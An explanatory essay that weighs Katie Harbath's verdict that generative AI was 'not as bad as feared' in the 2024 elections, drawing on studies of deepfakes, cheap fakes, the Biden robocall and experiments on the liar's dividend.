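# Katie Harbath on what generative AI did to the 2024 elections

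## Who Katie Harbath is and what she said before the votes were cast

Katie Harbath is an American consultant and writer on technology and elections who ran Facebook's global elections work for a decade. A week before the US presidential vote of November 2024, she concluded in her newsletter, Anchor Change, and its companion podcast, *Impossible Tradeoffs with Katie Harbath*, that AI was not as bad as feared. She also warned against relaxing before the 2026 and 2028 elections. By then she had been talking about the crowded 2024 election calendar for almost five years, since well before most voters had heard of generative AI.

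### Career and interests

Harbath came to technology through Republican politics. On the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Explainer Episode 63*, a Federalist Society podcast from early 2024, she recalled that her first campaign was in 2004, when people in the trade still spoke of the "e-Campaign". She helped build the Republican National Committee's first digital operation and worked as a digital strategist for the committee that supports Republican Senate candidates. By her own account in Anchor Change's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Facebook then hired her because it needed someone with Republican credibility whom Democrats would also trust. For two years she coded the company's election-day reminders for every country by herself, because there was no product team to do it yet. She left in March 2021, having stayed through the investigations of Russian interference in the 2016 election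 and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

Her team also taught politicians how to use Facebook, which drew scrutiny. In December 2017, Bloomberg reported that the unit had placed employees inside Donald Trump's 2016 campaign (Hillary Clinton's declined a similar offer), helped develop Narendra Modi's online presence in India and trained Rodrigo Duterte's campaign in the Philippines. Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, read parts of that report to her in *Katie Harbath on the 'Collision' of Tech and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2026). He was interviewing her about her memoir, *Disrupting Politics*, which had come out that October. He told her that in most of the meetings they had both attended over the past decade they had "sort of been on opposite sides of the table",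 because her defence of the industry did not sit right with him. She agreed, and replied that these were not easy questions. At Facebook, she said, she had had to explain the company's approach to critics like him and then take their recommendations back to the teams inside.

She now earns her living mainly by consulting for technology companies and non-profit organisations, according to Anchor Change's *Ethics and Transparency Disclosure*, and non-disclosure agreements prevent her from naming every client. She also earns money from newsletter subscriptions, a private briefing network at $500 a month and a merchandise shop. In early 2024 she was also working for Duco Experts, a firm that advises technology companies on policy and on preventing abuse of their services. Clients in the industry would presumably welcome the news that AI did elections little harm, while a newsletter and a briefing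 business about technology and democracy need the subject to stay urgent. These interests prove nothing about her judgment, but they are a reason to compare her October verdict with what she said before the outcome was known.

### The terms, the year and the forecasts

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Brookings, the Washington research institute, called it a novel challenge in a historic election year. For example, the front-runner in Indonesia's presidential race used an AI-generated cartoon of himself as his campaign image.

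A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI that shows a person saying or doing something that did not happen. In January 2024, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters got a phone call imitating President Joe Biden's voice, a case included in the Munich Security Conference's review of the election year. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by slowing, cutting or mislabelling a real recording. The best-known example is a video of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words.

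The liar's dividend is the benefit a public figure gains by falsely calling real evidence fake. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Kamala Harris, his opponent, had "A.I.'d" the crowd that met her plane. The crowd was real. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) opens its account of the election with this episode. In a passage that appears in the University of Virginia's *Is That Real?*, the law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney had explained that such a claim might work because people who have learned to distrust recordings will doubt genuine ones too.

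In 2024 the United States, India, Indonesia and Mexico all held national elections. This seldom happens, because the United States elects a president every four years, India and Indonesia hold national elections every five and Mexico elects a president every six. Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the European Union also voted that year. Harbath put the number of election dates in the upper 80s, across some 80 countries, and cautioned that everybody counts a little differently. Latkowski and Schiller write in *The First AI Elections* that a record four billion people were eligible to vote.

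Convincing fakes had become easy to make just as the 2024 elections approached, and some of the predictions were drastic. In spring 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two prominent critics of the technology industry, said that "2024 will be the last human election", reasoning that whoever had more computing power would win from then on. (The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* repeated the claim with open sarcasm.) Mustafa Suleyman (2023), himself the founder of an AI company, published *Ban the use of AI in elections* on 5 September 2023. That December the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said "I expect a tsunami of misinformation" in a report that Fortune (2023) carried, though he added that he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. Kapoor and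 Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, contrast that statement with their own earlier prediction that AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse.

The forecasters feared different things. Harris and Raskin made a claim about who would win, while Etzioni made one about how much falsehood would circulate. Large numbers of fakes could in principle circulate without changing a single result, so "not as bad as feared" means little unless we know which forecast the outcome is being compared with.

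### Her own statements, June 2023 to October 2024

Harbath's remarks from this period are much more measured, although the hosts' language about two of her podcast appearances might suggest otherwise. On 28 June 2023 she was the guest on The Dynamist's *Elections are so…Meta?* (2023). The host wrote in the episode description that the 2024 election was shaping up to be a "digital bloodbath". She also gave the Internet Law & Policy Foundry an undated interview, *Demystifying Election Security Misinformation with Katie Harbath*, whose description looks ahead to 2024. It covered false claims about election infrastructure, the role of AI in disinformation and ways to rebuild trust. Neither description contains a forecast by Harbath. The Foundry's hosts also called 2024 a "tsunami" year, but they were referring to a tsunami of elections rather than the tsunami of falsehoods Etzioni had meant.

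In Tech Brew's *The Generative Elections*, published on 13 September 2023, Harbath said she expected people to "stress-test" the platforms by probing what their rules on AI content would let through. The companies faced what she called a horse-and-cart problem, because they had to decide whether to announce a rule that they could at first enforce only after someone complained. She was confident that every platform would revise its policy several times, which she knew "drives people nuts". She also thought that campaigns abroad would copy American ones, so whatever happened in the US could have consequences worldwide. She was concerned that people would abuse services whose rules lagged behind the technology, but she made no prediction about votes.

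Within weeks she had a slogan for her attitude, "Panic Responsibly". In Anchor Change's *What I'm Reading* (2023), dated 22 October, she reminded subscribers of a recent post in which she had implored everyone to do so, and reported that the phrase was going down well at speaking events. On her website she now explains that the risks are real, panic is not a strategy, and the hard thinking has to happen before the crisis. Early in 2024 she called the phrase her mantra for the year, particularly on AI. She said that people who hear only "we don't know" from the experts become fearful and then refuse to touch the new tools at all, which she thought was a mistake because the technology was coming anyway.

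Harbath's advice to panic responsibly is sensible, but it is hardly a forecast, because it holds whether or not the fakes arrive. The testable claims are the specific worries she attached to it. She laid those out most fully in the Regulatory Transparency Project interview, which she recorded after Taiwan's vote in January 2024 and before Indonesia's on 14 February.

She had no doubt that people would use AI to do harm in elections, because some already had. About the effect she was openly unsure. The "big question", she said, was how much impact any of it would have. She compared AI in 2024 with social media in 2008, which Barack Obama's campaign used but which campaigns did not fully integrate until 2012. The comparison implies a slower build-up than Harris and Raskin had in mind, with more AI in later elections than in this one. (On the same timetable, the counterpart of 2012 would be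 2028.)

Audio deepfakes worried her most because audio has fewer contextual clues than video. She was also more worried about down-ballot races than about the presidential race. The media would quickly debunk a fake Joe Biden or Taylor Swift, but a candidate for Congress or a city council might have no local newspaper left to do that, and fact-checkers were already overwhelmed. She added that a few votes could decide a small race. Her example came from Baltimore, where a recording had surfaced of a school principal saying "unsavory things". He said it was AI, other people disagreed, and she did not claim to know who was right. The case is troubling either way. Either a deepfake had damaged an innocent man, or the recording was real and he was trying to benefit from the liar's dividend.

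Her other main worry was that the general talk about AI would itself further erode people's trust in elections. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually concealed effort to shape opinion, often run by a foreign state. It can do damage without persuading anyone, as long as people believe it worked. At Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now known, she and her colleagues called this perception hacking. Someone who wanted attention needed to make only one AI advertisement, she said, and the press coverage would leave the impression that such ads were spreading far more widely than they were. Trust in elections was already uneven. In polls she had worked on with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, Americans generally trusted the vote count in their own community and distrusted the count in other places. This kind of harm requires very few deepfakes, so a low tally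 of fakes at the end of the year would not by itself show that she had been wrong to worry.

She was skeptical of the quick remedies. She said that many people do not read labels on AI content, that phone screens have little room for them, and that Europe's cookie banners had mostly annoyed people. Several AI companies had banned political use of their tools, but users were already finding ways around the bans. She wanted companies to be more open about how much they could catch before anyone complained, and she thought regulators had given too little attention to the vendors who sell fake news stories and videos to campaigns. But she saw uses for AI, especially for small campaigns and issue groups that could not otherwise afford translation or design work.

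Some candidates deepfake themselves, which fits awkwardly with all of these worries. On 13 February 2024, the day before Indonesia's vote, Politico's technology podcast released *AI in elections?* (2024), in which the host, Steven Overly, talked with Harbath about this trend. The episode description gives two examples. The Indonesian front-runner, a military general, was campaigning with an AI-generated cartoon of himself, and in Pakistan a former prime minister had declared victory from prison with an AI-generated video. The description is in the programme's words, and the only phrase of Harbath's is "panic responsibly", in the title.

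Strictly, only the Pakistani video is a deepfake, since nobody takes a cartoon for a recording. It differs from the New Hampshire call because the man whose likeness it used wanted it made. Viewers may still be misled about whether he ever spoke the words, but the video doesn't attribute to him a position he rejects. Another video that went viral in Indonesia, which The Conversation described that February, showed the former president Suharto, who was dead and could not consent, endorsing his old party. In the interview from the preceding weeks, Harbath said the Indonesian campaigns' use of AI was not "nefarious" and was unlike anything she was seeing elsewhere in the world. This is hard to reconcile with what she had told Tech Brew in September about campaigns abroad copying American ones, since Indonesian campaigns seem to have used AI in this way first.

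None of Harbath's statements on record from before mid-October 2024 predicts that AI would swing votes. Her remark about close local races comes nearest, but it says only that a fake could matter there. The fears she later judged excessive were therefore mostly other people's. She was also not early in calling them excessive. On 3 September 2024, CNAS's *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (2024) described earlier warnings of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" as exaggerated, and the Munich Security Conference, reviewing the elections held through that month, judged AI tactics less prevalent than expected.

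## Did AI fakes change votes in 2024?

Harbath wrote in her post "The Long Tail Election", of about 30 October 2024, that "AI isn't as bad as feared". The claim was third in her list of five things to remember, and she offered no data for it. Americans had not finished voting, so she can only have been judging the campaign up to that point and elections already held in other countries. Little of the post is about fakes. Harbath took the title from a twenty-year-old Wired essay on niche markets, and argued that political information had splintered in the same way, across podcasts, newsletters and influencers on many platforms.

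Chow (2024), in *AI's Underwhelming Impact On the 2024 Elections*, which Time ran on 30 October, also called the effects modest.

Later in election week, Harbath joined Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda at Georgetown University, on a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *Understanding the Information Environment of the 2024 Election* (2024). Harbath again compared AI in 2024 with social media in 2008, and expected campaigns in four years to be using AI to model voters, create advertisements and decide where to buy them. She did not say whether fakes had changed any votes. When an audience member asked what had won the election "in the information sphere", DiResta said she didn't think anyone knew yet, and the moderator took the next question before Harbath had answered.

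Harbath said at the Council on Foreign Relations that outsiders were "a lot more in the dark" than before. X had withdrawn the data access that researchers relied on, Facebook had not repeated its 2020 research, and a lot of political advertising had moved to streaming television. She thought the companies had done this by design, because people cannot criticise what they cannot see. This limits how far anyone can trust a verdict on 2024, including her own remark of the week before, though she was not talking about that remark. AI may have seemed less bad than feared partly because so few people could see what was happening.

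### What a fake has to do to change a result

For a fake to change the result of an election, somebody has to make it, and it has to reach people who have not decided whom to vote for or whether to vote at all. Those people have to believe it, and the belief has to change their choice or their turnout. Enough of them also have to live where the race is close. The table follows two fakes through these steps. All the numbers in it are invented.

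| Step | Presidential race | City council race |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the fake | 5,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Of those, undecided | 500,000 (10%) | 1,000 (25%) |
| Of those, believe it | 100,000 (20%) | 500 (50%) |
| Of those, change their choice or turnout | 2,000 (2%) | 50 (10%) |
| Of those, live where the race is close | 300 (15%) | 50 (100%) |

A voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, and one who stays home moves it by one. So even if all 300 people in the presidential column lived in the same state and switched the same way, they would move the margin there by only 600 votes. Trump won Wisconsin, the closest of the seven battleground states, by about 29,000. In the council race, 50 switchers would move the margin by 100 votes, enough to reverse an 80-vote win.

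I would not read much into the particular percentages, but the structure matters.

The percentages are multiplied together, so one small percentage in the column keeps the final number small, however many people saw the fake. The second column also shows why Harbath had worried more about down-ballot races than about the presidency. A fake needs far less reach to matter in a down-ballot race, and more of the people who see it may believe it where there is no local newspaper to debunk it.

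### How many fakes there were

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known attempt to check the fears against actual cases. They reviewed all 78 cases in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In 22 cases, candidates or supporters had used AI for campaigning, apparently to improve the material in 19 of those. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the 78 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Without those, 39 of the remaining 74 cases showed no intent to deceive.

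For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make the same content without AI, by hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database had actually used a hired actor, and WIRED had wrongly listed it as AI.

This is good evidence that the known deceptions could have been made without AI. It is weaker evidence about cost in general, because a few hundred dollars is trivial for a foreign government but may well deter someone with a grudge against a council candidate. Pricing fakes one at a time also ignores the advantage of making a thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI makes content cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that extra fakes compete for the same limited attention.

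The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit that teaches people to judge what they read, catalogued viral falsehoods of every kind about the presidential race. Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheap fakes appeared in its records seven times as often as AI-generated content. They cite even wider gaps abroad, including in Bangladesh, where cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

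News Literacy Project staff examined 941 pieces of false content in all, according to the group's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. Many were neither cheap fakes nor deepfakes, so AI's share of the whole catalogue must be well below the one in eight that the seven-to-one ratio might suggest. The group's *Track the trends* reports that the most common tactic was the "sheer assertion", a claim with no picture or recording to support it. One invented story marked "BREAKING" drew more than two million views.

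Such tallies give every item the same weight, whether a hundred people saw it or several million. An AI-altered video of Kamala Harris apparently rambling through a speech at Howard University had over four million views on X, according to the Partnership on AI's *What role did AI play in the 2024 U.S. election*, which suggests that it may have harmed her image. That is possible, but watching the video doesn't mean believing it, and nobody knows how many of the viewers were undecided.

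Many of the widely shared items were not meant to persuade. Trump posted a cartoonish AI image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, and he and his supporters often shared AI memes mocking Harris. Zeve Sanderson, who directs a centre on social media and politics at New York University, said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that this use of AI is not meant to change people's minds. The Atlantic Council (2024) had similarly noticed in October that audiences treated most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence.

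### The Biden robocall

The New Hampshire call was different because it was meant to change what voters did. It asked people not to vote in the state's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant, commissioned the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined him $6 million.

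Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call was a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily, and that rules against such calls had existed for years. They consider its effect unclear. To be fooled, a voter had to believe that the president was personally calling to ask them to stay home. The Partnership on AI reports a suspicion that the call had no effect on the primary.

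The call, the most famous deepfake of the year, did not change who won. It reached at most 25,000 voters, and Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won as a write-in candidate by more than 50,000 votes. Even if the call had kept everyone it reached at home, and all of them had wanted to vote for his nearest rival, Biden would still have won. Its effect on turnout is still unknown. Researchers could in principle compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar people who were not, but Kapoor and Narayanan cite no such comparison.

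### Why it is hard to change a vote

Even a fake that reaches undecided voters and convinces them may not change what they do. This is the main reason Simon and Altay (2025) give in *Don't Panic (Yet)* for thinking that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Many voters formed a party loyalty early in life and interpret new information through it, and their social groups and circumstances also influence them. They also have far more to read and watch than they have time for, so most messages never reach their intended audience.

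The experimental results that Simon and Altay review are surprising given how much campaigns spend on persuasion. The 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, including $1.35 billion for advertisements in the presidential race on Google and Meta. In 2017 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. The average was also zero in nine experiments they ran themselves. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how favourably people saw the candidates.

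Some campaigns can have an effect even if the average effect is zero. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters produced small differences in turnout, which the experiment was large enough to detect. Kalla and Broockman's estimate is also for general elections, where most voters can rely on party labels to choose a candidate. In a primary every candidate has the same label, so the finding does not directly apply to a case like New Hampshire.

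A more serious problem is that these experiments tested ordinary campaigning. A forged recording of a candidate taking a bribe might sway people whom no advertisement could. Simon and Altay cite research showing that corrections reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. If removing a false belief barely changes votes, planting one may not change many either. Planting a belief isn't the exact reverse of removing one, since a shocking lie could do its damage before anyone corrects it, but the finding does count against the idea that a fake wins or loses a vote every time someone believes it.

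Kapoor and Narayanan add that most people who seek out political falsehoods are partisans who already agree with the message. These people may readily believe and share a fake, but they would have voted the same way without it. The two researchers acknowledge that this reasoning fits best where the electorate is polarised, the race is close and the main parties can reach voters equally well. Those conditions fit the United States in 2024 better than many of the other countries that voted.

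### What the counts leave out

All of this evidence is indirect. None of the work described here measured the effect of AI fakes on an election result, and the counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (March 2025), Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta objected to confident verdicts on both sides. They thought the early alarm had rested on very little evidence, but considered it just as rash to declare, as Kapoor and Narayanan do in the title of their essay, that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

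They had learned this from trying to build a database. Their team at New York University worked with the American Association of Political Consultants to get material straight from the campaigns, but received very few submissions, perhaps because voters dislike the use of AI. Meta and Google label some political advertisements made with AI, but they left the labels out of the data that researchers could search, so research assistants scrolled through the advertisements by hand, looking for a small grey line reading "digitally created". The team ended up with 71 examples, many of which had already made national news.

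Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may be missing many entries, but they are somewhat reassured that other lists are about as short. The German Marshall Fund's, for instance, had 133 entries. The experience of Brennen and colleagues makes this less reassuring. If several teams can see only the same small part of what circulates, their lists will be similar however much they miss. A Purdue University team that also collected posts by ordinary users, going back to 2017, found just under 500 examples.

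Private messages are even harder to count. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that more people now get their news through encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, which outsiders can do little to monitor. It adds that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 election became clear only years later. The Atlantic Council considered it almost certain that states such as Russia, Iran or China had run, or would run, AI operations that nobody had yet discovered.

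How much this weakens Harbath's verdict depends on the race. To swing a presidential election, the missing fakes would have to be numerous or widely seen, and also far more persuasive than billions of dollars of advertising. Fakes that reach millions of people are unlikely to stay hidden, although one that spreads through thousands of private groups might. The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* reports no evidence of a meaningful effect on the results, which is reasonably reassuring about the presidency but much less so about a council race, where a few dozen votes can be enough and a fake might pass through one neighbourhood's group chat without any researcher hearing of it. Brennen and colleagues looked for AI in such contests and found some, including deceptively altered images from a candidate for governor, but they could not say how common it was.

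### If AI was not needed to deceive

Cheap fakes are usually cited as evidence that AI did little harm. They do support that conclusion, because AI's effect is the difference between the election that took place and one in which the same people didn't have it. If they could have told the same lies with an actor or simple editing, AI added little. But cheap fakes are not good news about elections, since the lies may still have misled a great many people.

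Kapoor and Narayanan's examples include a speech in India in which the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi predicted that Narendra Modi would not win, edited to remove the word "not", and a video in the United States that used stage actors to falsely implicate Harris in a hit-and-run. Other claims needed no editing. DiResta told the Council on Foreign Relations that the rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets began on social media, passed through influencers to leading politicians, and dominated the news for about two weeks. Trump repeatedly claimed that noncitizens were voting, which happens extremely rarely. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that by October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. Some of them would no doubt have worried anyway, but it is hard to see how a deepfake could have added to that concern.

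A small effect of AI does not mean there was little deception. Harbath did not make this argument in the panel discussion, where she never mentioned cheap fakes, but two remarks in her October post point towards it. She wrote that some people were asking whether their work since 2016 had been for nothing, given the amount of disinformation online. She assured them that it had not, without disputing that there was a lot of disinformation. Two items further down the same list, she wrote that AI was not as bad as feared. Both remarks can be true if AI played little part in most of the disinformation.

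## Does the possibility of fakes weaken trust in real evidence?

A fake can change a vote only if somebody believes it, but people who know how easy it is to fake a recording may stop believing real ones. Counting deepfakes would not measure this loss of trust. Even if AI fakes changed no votes in 2024, the technology may have made it easier for politicians to escape blame for what they really said and did.

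Harbath does not appear to have discussed the liar's dividend by name. In December 2023 she forecast that AI use in the coming elections would not be "at the scale yet that everyone imagines". An article in The Journalist's Resource follows that forecast with a warning about the liar's dividend, but the warning is not hers. She came closest early in 2024, when she worried that all the talk about AI would further erode trust in elections.

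Since her October 2024 post on the splintering of political information, Harbath has mostly discussed trust in connection with people leaving the mainstream media. The week after the post, she told the Council on Foreign Relations that students found reporters and mainstream news "not that authentic" and preferred YouTubers because they knew who the YouTubers were as people. In Anchor Change's *The Impossible Tradeoffs*, her forecast for the 2026 midterms, she wrote that individual journalists, influencers and podcasters "have the trust institutions lost". She did not blame AI for the loss in either remark, and the evidence on the liar's dividend comes from other people.

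### How the lie works

Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend in a 2019 law review article on deepfakes, but politicians were already using the tactic. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two cases from 2017. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them, and accused his opponents of trying to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and urged people to be patient.

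In both cases, a politician faces true evidence that would normally lose him support, and he calls it fake. This gives his supporters, who would otherwise have to choose between him and the evidence, a reason to stay loyal, especially if he blames their common enemies, as Fouts did. Schiff and colleagues call this oppositional rallying. People without strong loyalties may become unsure and hesitate to punish him for something that may not have happened, which the researchers call informational uncertainty. Dastis's answer invited this uncertainty, which did not require him to convince anyone that a particular photograph was fake.

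*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem in probability, in which the doubt a denial creates depends on how common people believe fakes to be. In an example with invented numbers, politicians deny every fake recording of themselves and half of the real ones. A viewer who thinks that 2 in 100 damaging recordings are fake should expect 51 denials, 2 of them about fakes, so a denied recording has only a 4% chance of being fake. A viewer who thinks that 30 in 100 are fake should expect 65 denials, 30 of them about fakes, which raises the chance to 46%. The same false denial therefore works better on the second viewer, whether or not that viewer is right about how common fakes are.

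Aviv Ovadya, who studies AI's impact on democracy at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is quoted in a Sun Journal story as expecting a "contagion effect", in which politicians who see others escape criticism by blaming AI do the same. But if everyone caught on tape denied it, viewers would learn nothing from a denial, and the second viewer's doubt would fall from 46% back to 30%. So the lie may become less effective as more politicians tell it, at least among viewers who notice.

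### The crowd that met Harris's plane

Trump's false claim that the crowd photographed at Harris's plane was fake followed the same steps, although it concerned his opponent's popularity rather than a scandal of his own. His supporters could now discount a sign that he might lose, and people who had not been there might wonder whether the crowd was real. The side of the plane showed no reflection of the crowd because the plane was angled away from the people, as the Atlantic Council explains, but the missing reflection was widely shared as proof of a fake. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own photographs.

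With so many witnesses, the claim was easy to disprove. A lone audio recording, like the one of the Baltimore school principal, gives the public much less to check. But as Ovadya said in MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* in 2019, someone can prove that a real thing is real and still not get the public to believe it. It is unclear how many people believed Trump, or whether the claim helped him.

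Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that the power of deepfakes to do major harm is "highly conditional" in liberal political systems with sophisticated mass media. The episode at the plane supports this, since press photographers could settle the matter for anyone who trusted them. If Harbath is right that many people no longer trust them, their photographs will convince fewer people than they used to.

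### What the experiments found

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

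In two of the experiments, with 2,503 and 4,432 participants, some people watched a video of the politician making the remark and others read a transcript. The table shows how much each statement raised support compared with silence. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Evidence | Politician's statement | February 2021 | November 2022 |
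|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text | Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video | Hard to know what is true | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video | Opponents are to blame | No significant effect | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read a transcript said they would not support the politician when he stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when he made a false claim of misinformation. As the researchers expected, people from the politician's own party responded most to an attack on opponents, shifting by 0.28 standard deviations. People from the other party also shifted, by 0.17.

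These results do not show that AI was responsible. The politicians who answered a text report denied the story and complained of misinformation, which they could have done long before deepfakes existed. In another experiment with 2,996 participants, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage of 0.06 over the plain denial could be due to chance. The liar's dividend may therefore be little more than the old advantage of denial. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that plain denials may also work better than they used to, because people are already unsure what is true.

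It is also unclear how much the lie depends on people believing it. In the final experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. The earlier experiments measured belief less precisely and mostly found no such drop, even though support for the politician rose. Some participants may not have believed him but liked seeing a politician stand up to the media.

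In a real campaign the effect could be smaller, because a politician may deny a story days after it appears and fact-checkers may answer the denial. In the one experiment that included a fact-check, the fact-check eliminated the politician's gain, although that gain was only 0.08. The effect could be larger for a politician who is still in office and has allies to repeat the denial.

### Whether video is still harder to deny

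Schiff and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that the lie mostly failed against video. However, they collected their last data in November 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% by the second video experiment. This growing awareness may be why blaming opponents worked against video the second time, but the experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high, so the cause is unclear.

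Even before that, people did not fully trust video. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes if the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The researchers surveyed 5,724 people in autumn 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

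A newer experiment found that falsely calling a real video a deepfake helped politicians more than apologising did. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine clips of two American state politicians slurring their words, alongside an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. They rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7 after the deepfake claim, and at 3.0 each after the apology. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

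Much of this gap may be due to the apology, because a politician who apologises confirms having been drunk at work, which would lower most people's opinion. Schiff and colleagues instead compared the lie about video with silence. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, the belief that the video was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Most participants were students, and few are likely to have known the politicians.

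Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, so even their experiment predates the video generators of 2025 and 2026. Better generated video gives people more reason to accept a false denial, so the difference between text and video may have shrunk. But nobody appears to have repeated the original comparison since, and the new study's design is too different to show that it has.

### A lasting fall in trust

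False claims of misinformation can help a politician escape a scandal. They would do much more damage if they gradually taught people to distrust all evidence, but there is far less support for this. Schiff and colleagues expected a false claim of misinformation to lower trust in the media, but found no significant effect compared with silence. Trust was already low, as only between 23% and 33% of the participants who saw no such claim trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right.

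Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on media trust either. Participants who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was modest (−0.20). They may have suspected the video because they already distrusted the media.

All of these experiments measured people's reactions to one or two lies, but years of such lies might have a different effect. To find out, researchers would need a panel study that questions the same people repeatedly and records what they have seen, which neither team conducted. Even with a panel study, it would be hard to isolate the effect of AI, because people who distrust the news also choose different sources, and those sources may give them other reasons for distrust.

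Surveys show that much of the suspicion is older than generative AI. Schiff and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, in which 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes and 90% said altered videos and images caused confusion.

Distrust on election day in 2024 also arose without AI. DiResta told the Council on Foreign Relations that voting machines really had broken down in parts of Pennsylvania that supported Trump. Officials gave the standard instruction to leave ballots in a locked box for later scanning, and people online took this as proof of a plan to steal the election. She thought the allegations had faded only because Trump won. If so, many people's trust in the count depended on the result and had little to do with any recording, real or fake.

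### The concern in 2026

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), a September Axios report, describes an advertisement by Ken Paxton, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas. It showed a realistic AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, talking about biological sex, God and Christianity. The advertisement was based on Talarico's real statements, but changed some of the wording and left out some of the context. A conservative non-profit group had already released several AI-generated advertisements against Talarico by June, according to *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026).

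Paxton's advertisement may have made Talarico's real remarks easier to dismiss, because his defenders could truthfully reply that the video was a deepfake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own. She also thought that people tire of constant vigilance and end up assuming content is fake until someone proves it real.

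Nate Persily of Stanford worried less about people falling for fakes than about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. He thought Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions and that AI makes this worse. That is plausible, but it is an expert's judgment, not a measurement of AI's effect.

Some extra suspicion is now reasonable. According to *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything its fact-checkers examine. Fact-checkers choose doubtful material, so fakes must be a much smaller share of what people ordinarily see. But viewers who think fakes are more common than in 2024 are probably right, and they will more easily believe someone who falsely claims that real evidence is fake.

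### Whether the alarm makes it worse

If people find denials more credible when they believe fakes are common, exaggerated warnings about deepfakes help liars even where fakes are rare. Grohmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that awareness of misinformation can make people less willing to believe accurate information. Harbath's early worry about perception hacking was much the same.

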